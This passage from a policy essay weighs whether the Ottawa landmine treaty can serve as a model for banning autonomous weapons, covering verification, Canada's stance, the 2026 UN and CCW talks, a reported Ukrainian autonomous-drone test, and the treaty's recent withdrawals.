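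Cheating on a ban might also come to light earlier, during development. In a working paper, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic network, accepts that an army could secretly prepare an autonomous option for drones that it officially keeps under human control (ICRAC 2018). But it argues that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials, which would be hard to hide. That may hold for large swarms, but the Ukrainian test, which involved ten quadcopters, stayed out of the news for about two years.

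The Ottawa Treaty never depended on strict inspection. Its members could accept this because a hidden store of mines would not win a war, and because a mine laid illegally stays in the ground as evidence. A state that secretly kept autonomous weapons might gain an advantage in battle, so its rivals will want more assurance than mine-ban members did, even though checks can provide less of it.

### Would a ban hold back civilian research?

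In his 2016 statement for Mines Action Canada, Hannon said that a ban would not affect funding for AI or robotics research. A robotics executive had told campaigners at a workshop that a system able to make a "kill or not kill" decision had no other application. Hannon contrasted this "kill decision" with sensors, communications, encryption and virtual reality, which have many peaceful uses and would not be affected by a ban.

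The claim rests on one unnamed executive, and it is true only of the last step. Before an autonomous drone can attack a person, it has to find and track them in video. Software that does this also helps cars avoid pedestrians and rescue teams find survivors. For Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiastic user of the military version, who says the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, when a person may not see it, and marks it with a small square. Only the instruction to attack whatever is in the square has no civilian use, and it need not be hard to write. Kallenborn notes that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built automatic paintball turrets at home.

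A treaty that forbade only that last step would spare civilian research. Hannon argued in 2019 that it would even help such research by keeping the stigma of killer robots away from useful technology. But with so little forbidden, a violator could buy almost everything else on the open market. If governments responded by controlling the shared parts, such as AI chips or recognition software, the ban would affect civilian researchers after all. Mines never raised this problem because their fuses have no peaceful use.

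### Are there victims yet?

Horowitz and Macdonald also thought the campaign would struggle because autonomous weapons had caused no casualties. Pictures of people maimed by mines had shocked and shamed governments into acting, and campaigners against killer robots had nothing similar to show.

That was in 2017. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, though the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made a more direct claim when he told New Scientist about the test of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kokhanovskyy's account is a manufacturer's description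 of a single test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August.

It is hard to say how far the practice has spread. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. By August 2026, The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) counted AI-enabled drones that strike supply lines among the main parts of Ukraine's strategy. But "AI-enabled" can mean only that software steers the drone on the last stretch after a pilot has picked the target, so these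 reports do not show how many drones select targets without a pilot. The ICRC, however, says that autonomous weapons are in use.

The 2017 objection is now factually out of date, but its political point still holds. The known victims are enemy soldiers, whose deaths became public two years later because a manufacturer mentioned them. Hospitals cannot count the victims of autonomous weapons as they once counted mine injuries, because the wounds look like those from any other drone. The campaign may never have photographs like those that helped to ban mines, even if the weapons become common.

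The Ukrainian test supports Hannon in one respect. The Oxford Internet Institute's listing of the story, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), says that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. A drone set this way distinguishes civilians from soldiers no better than a mine does, so only the choice of area protects anyone.

### Would the major powers give them up?

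Rogers argued that states rarely accept a full ban on a weapon they find useful. The United States refused to give up mines because it wanted them in Korea, where the North's army was larger, and the main users of cluster munitions stayed out of the 2008 treaty. Rogers expected autonomous weapons to be far more useful than either, so considered a ban futile. Horowitz and Macdonald similarly argued that newer technology could do most of what mines did by the 1990s, but that autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, fight faster than people can, and keep working when the radio link fails. A state would also worry about being the only one without them.

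The war in Ukraine supports this, especially the point about radio links. Both armies jam each other's drones, and the Institute for the Study of War lists getting past jamming and needing fewer human operators among the reasons both want AI. Ukraine forbids its drones to choose human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the rule. If a country finds it hard to keep its own rule during a war, a treaty would come under the same pressure.

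A weapon's usefulness can change, though. Armies had long treated mines as indispensable, and campaigners had to produce studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts. The withdrawals of Russia's neighbours from the landmine ban suggest that a weapon can also become useful again. A ban on autonomous weapons need not cover the uses that armies can most easily justify. Altmann would exempt close-in defences such as the American Phalanx, a gun with an automatic mode. In 2024 he thought that armies did not yet depend on the weapons he wanted to ban, but that they might within a few years.

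Hannon answered the argument about major powers by saying that a treaty also changes behaviour in countries that stay outside it. In his 2019 statement for Mines Action Canada, he said that arms manufacturers and financial institutions in such countries had stopped making cluster munitions or investing in them, because the association damaged their reputations and profits. He named no companies. For mines, Horowitz and Macdonald put world stocks at around 50 million in 2017, down from 100 million in the 1990s, but the fall includes mines that members destroyed because the treaty obliged them to, so it is weak evidence of change in countries outside the treaty.

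Even if Hannon was right about cluster munitions, the effect would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. A bank can check whether a company has stopped making cluster bombs, but a drone maker can sell an aircraft for lawful use under remote control, and somebody else can add the autonomous software later. Investors would have little to object to unless the company advertised the autonomous capability. Reputation also matters less to a government that thinks its security depends on the weapon, and Horowitz and Macdonald doubted that China or Russia would follow a treaty in that case.

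## Have states followed the path that produced the landmine ban?

In 1996, Canada moved the effort to ban landmines out of the CCW within five months of the conference that had failed to agree on a ban. States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, but by December 2026 no government had offered to host negotiations elsewhere, although Hannon had spent years asking his own government to do so.

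### Hannon's appeals to Canada

On Parliament Hill in April 2014, Hannon reminded journalists that Canada had led the movement against landmines, and he called the result "one of the most successful international treaties of our era". He wanted Canada to lead again on killer robots, but the timing was poor. According to Global News, the Conservative government did not react directly, and only members of the Liberal and New Democratic parties came to the campaign's private breakfast. The government had not yet signed the UN's 2013 Arms Trade Treaty or ratified the cluster munitions ban.

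In 2017, with the Liberals in power, more than 200 AI researchers in Canada signed an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. They asked him to announce support for a ban at the CCW meeting a week later, which would have made Canada the 20th country to do so, and to work with other states on a new agreement. Hannon went further in a response that Mines Action Canada published, saying Canada should also "lead a process" to keep the weapons off the battlefield. Erin Hunt, then the organisation's programme coordinator, used the letter to answer governments that feared a ban would damage AI research. The letter is better evidence on that point than the single robotics executive Hannon had cited in 2016, though the signatories were self-selected and may not have been typical of their field.

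Early in 2018, Hannon presented his "game plan", which drew lessons from the Ottawa Treaty, to the Halifax branch of the Canadian International Council, a foreign policy group. In an accompanying blog post, he wrote that it was decision time for Canada. In the passage that Mines Action Canada quotes, Hannon says that stopping the weapons will take political will from many countries, and asks whether they have it and "more importantly the courage to use it".

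### A mandate that came to nothing

Hannon seemed to get his answer in December 2019, when Canada's new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, received a written mandate to promote an international ban on killer robots, covering both their development and their use. Until then Canada had argued that existing law was enough, according to *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), an article in The Ploughshares Monitor, a Canadian peace research group's magazine. The article suggested that Canada and other supporters of a ban might need to go outside the CCW. But when Champagne set out his priorities in Montreal in February 2020, he did not mention autonomous weapons or any other disarmament issue.

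Two years later, The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) reported that the mandate had passed to the next minister, Marc Garneau, had apparently lapsed under Mélanie Joly, and "was never implemented". In March 2022 Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing a set of principles and good practices, which appeared to be voluntary. It did not join the 23 countries behind a rival proposal for limits on certain weapons. The magazine suggests that Canada was following its allies, above all the United States, and that the defence department wanted to keep its options open. This explanation is partly guesswork, as the magazine's tentative wording shows, but it is consistent with Canada's decision to join its allies' proposal.

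Canada explained its position more fully in the views it sent to the UN in 2024. It opposes fully autonomous weapons but finds it "unclear at this stage" what gaps a new treaty would fill. Canada defines a fully autonomous weapon as one without "appropriate human involvement" and says such a weapon already breaks international humanitarian law, so it can oppose these weapons without supporting a treaty against them. Sweden, by contrast, had wanted a protocol on blinding lasers even though it already considered them illegal. Canada's definition leaves open how much human involvement is appropriate, which Canada wanted states to settle by consensus.

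Canada's defence strategy for AI requires a "human in the loop" wherever lethal force is involved. Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, doubts that the country can keep to this while the United States and China race to automate their weapons. Martin (July 2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, described Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity". Canada had spoken in favour of a ban and contributed working papers to the CCW, but had avoided any concrete support for negotiating binding rules. Martin argues that the draft before the CCW's experts already matched what Canada said it wanted on human control and the law of war. If that is right, Canada could have backed negotiations without changing its policy on the weapons.

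Canada was not among the seven states that formally proposed negotiations that November. Four of the seven (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico) had worked with Canada in the core group for the landmine ban.

### Why has nobody left the CCW?

In his March 2019 statement at the CCW, Hannon called on states to negotiate a treaty "either here or elsewhere". The case for negotiating outside the CCW became much stronger over the next three years, and Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) sets it out in detail.

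At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most members wanted a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that opposed it, so the conference told its experts only to "consider proposals" and elaborate "possible measures". In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because sanctions had made it hard for its diplomats to travel, and the experts lost two of their five days. In July, Russia and India tried to stop a campaign group from commenting on the draft report. Human Rights Watch concluded that the CCW had "run its course" on this subject.

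It proposed following one of two routes. The first was an independent process like Ottawa's, which Norway had already copied for cluster munitions. When the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate on those weapons, Norway announced on the last day that it would hold its own talks. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin fifteen months later. The second route runs through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2016, 123 states voted there to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted a treaty the next year with one vote against, which would have been enough to block it under a consensus rule.

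Human Rights Watch credits the success of these processes to a purpose agreed at the outset, voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. The landmine and cluster munitions conferences never voted on their treaties, but Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote made delegates more willing to compromise. That is plausible, though everyone entitled to vote had already endorsed the goal, so it is hard to know how much the voting rule added.

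The three precedents also differ in who took part. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the process to ban them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. No nuclear-armed state joined the talks on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch counts this as an advantage, since no participant was trying to weaken the text. Their absence made drafting easier, but the treaty's members have promised not to acquire weapons that most of them never had. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States boycotted could be similarly limited, though it would at least bind any other producers that joined.

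That prospect keeps some governments in the CCW. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and that every country with the advanced technology should take part in making them. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) defends this position, arguing that a protocol without China, North Korea and Russia would bind Japan but not those neighbours. Human Rights Watch answers, as Hannon did, that a treaty can influence states outside it by stigmatising the weapon, but a government worried about its neighbours may not want to rely on stigma. Some supporters of a treaty told Human Rights Watch privately that starting a second process while proposals were under consideration in Geneva might look like bad faith.

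Negotiations have been delayed despite wide support for them. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The 1996 landmine resolution had about as much support, but it urged states to conclude a ban, and Canada had already set a date for signing one. The 2026 resolution sent the matter back to the CCW, where Russia or the United States alone could block it.

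### The decision of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, so the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, was the obvious occasion to start them. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates worked informally all week.

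They had very different proposals before them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, and argued that the remaining disagreements belonged in the negotiations instead of in another round of discussion. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed. It also maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares these proposals, and a compromise that appeared in a conference paper, with what states adopted:

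| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

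The decision came after talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. It instructs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and according to Rauf, Russia insisted on dropping a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts, who also work by consensus, must recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. They will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

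This is some progress, because since 2023 the group had been allowed to prepare only the "elements" of an instrument, and now it must write the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the elements the experts agreed on in September. These don't cover weapons for which a person has chosen the specific target and the time of attack. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. States should also adopt safeguards against automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

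Measures of this kind correspond to the positive obligations in Hannon's 2020 proposal, but his prohibitions are missing. The ICRC told the conference that the experts had been unable to agree on what to prohibit, beyond restating the general law. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support, but the final text omitted it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could also see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But Stop Killer Robots, the campaign Hannon helped to found, complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign had published its count of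 the states supporting such an instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against these weapons. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urges dissatisfied states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", the same conclusion Canada had reached about mines. Rauf thinks the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to do this, but that whether they do so depends on what happens in the next two years.

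The compromise has probably made leaving the talks harder in the meantime. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 acted after conferences had plainly refused what the pro-ban states wanted. In 2026 the pro-ban states got a programme of work, a deadline and a chance, however small, of a binding protocol at the end. A government that walked out now would have to explain why it could not wait until 2028. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) also offers a case for patience, having argued earlier in the year that a "ban or bust" view of the talks may hide how much states already agree on. The elements give this some support, but Russia and the United States could accept all of them without giving up a weapon.

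Hunt, Hannon's successor, has kept Hannon's position on where states should negotiate. In a 2025 statement to the CCW's experts, published by Mines Action Canada, Hunt said it was time to negotiate and that states must decide whether to do so in the CCW "or another body". He did not mention landmines. Instead, he quoted engineering students at the University of Ottawa who had spent a term converting toy battle robots to peaceful uses and then written manifestos from the robots' point of view.

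### How is the landmine ban itself faring?

Hannon's appeals all assumed that the Ottawa Treaty was a success, and for most of its history the figures supported that assumption. Hunt (2026) reports in *Defiant not Naïve* that annual casualties fell from more than 20,000 in the early 1990s to 6,279 by 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, the treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines by 2022. Hermon and Siekierski note in *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty* that more than 160 states still belonged to it in early 2026. Clearance also continues, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the total cleared in 2025 at 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 anti-personnel mines.

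But casualties are rising again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The total includes victims of other unexploded munitions. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Withdrawals from the treaty cannot have caused the rise, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 and notice takes six months. All five have now left, and Poland was the last to do so, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

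The five governments said they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. Hunt accepts that the threat is real but denies that anti-personnel mines would help, since they do nothing against drones, air strikes or artillery. In 2024 the Estonian and Latvian militaries had said they did not need them. Minefields can also hurt the side that lays them. Hunt attributes about a tenth of Australia's casualties in the Vietnam War to a single minefield that Australian forces had laid. More recently, extensive minefields in Nagorno-Karabakh failed to stop Azerbaijan from retaking the territory. Hunt concludes from conversations with the five governments that leaving was a public relations decision to reassure frightened voters.

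Some of this is persuasive, especially the evidence from the two Baltic militaries. The example of Nagorno-Karabakh is weaker, because a minefield that an army eventually crosses may still have slowed it down and caused casualties. If Hunt is right about the politics, the withdrawals weaken Hannon's model more than they would if mines were militarily vital, because nearly thirty years of stigma could not keep five democracies from taking back a weapon of little use. Autonomous drones are likely to be far more useful to those countries, and if Russia refused to join a treaty banning them, the five would again face a neighbour that was not bound by the ban.

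A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal, so in July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was "suspending" its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. Mines Action Canada had spent three years lobbying for Canadian money to clear Ukrainian land, and now had to ask whether Ukraine might mine it again. At the members' annual meeting that year, Canada said the obligations bind "at all times and under all circumstances", and mainly blamed Russia's invasion for the pressure on the treaty. Canada has said nothing nearly as firm in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The members affirmed that they may not suspend the convention, but asked Ukraine only to "further engage" with them.
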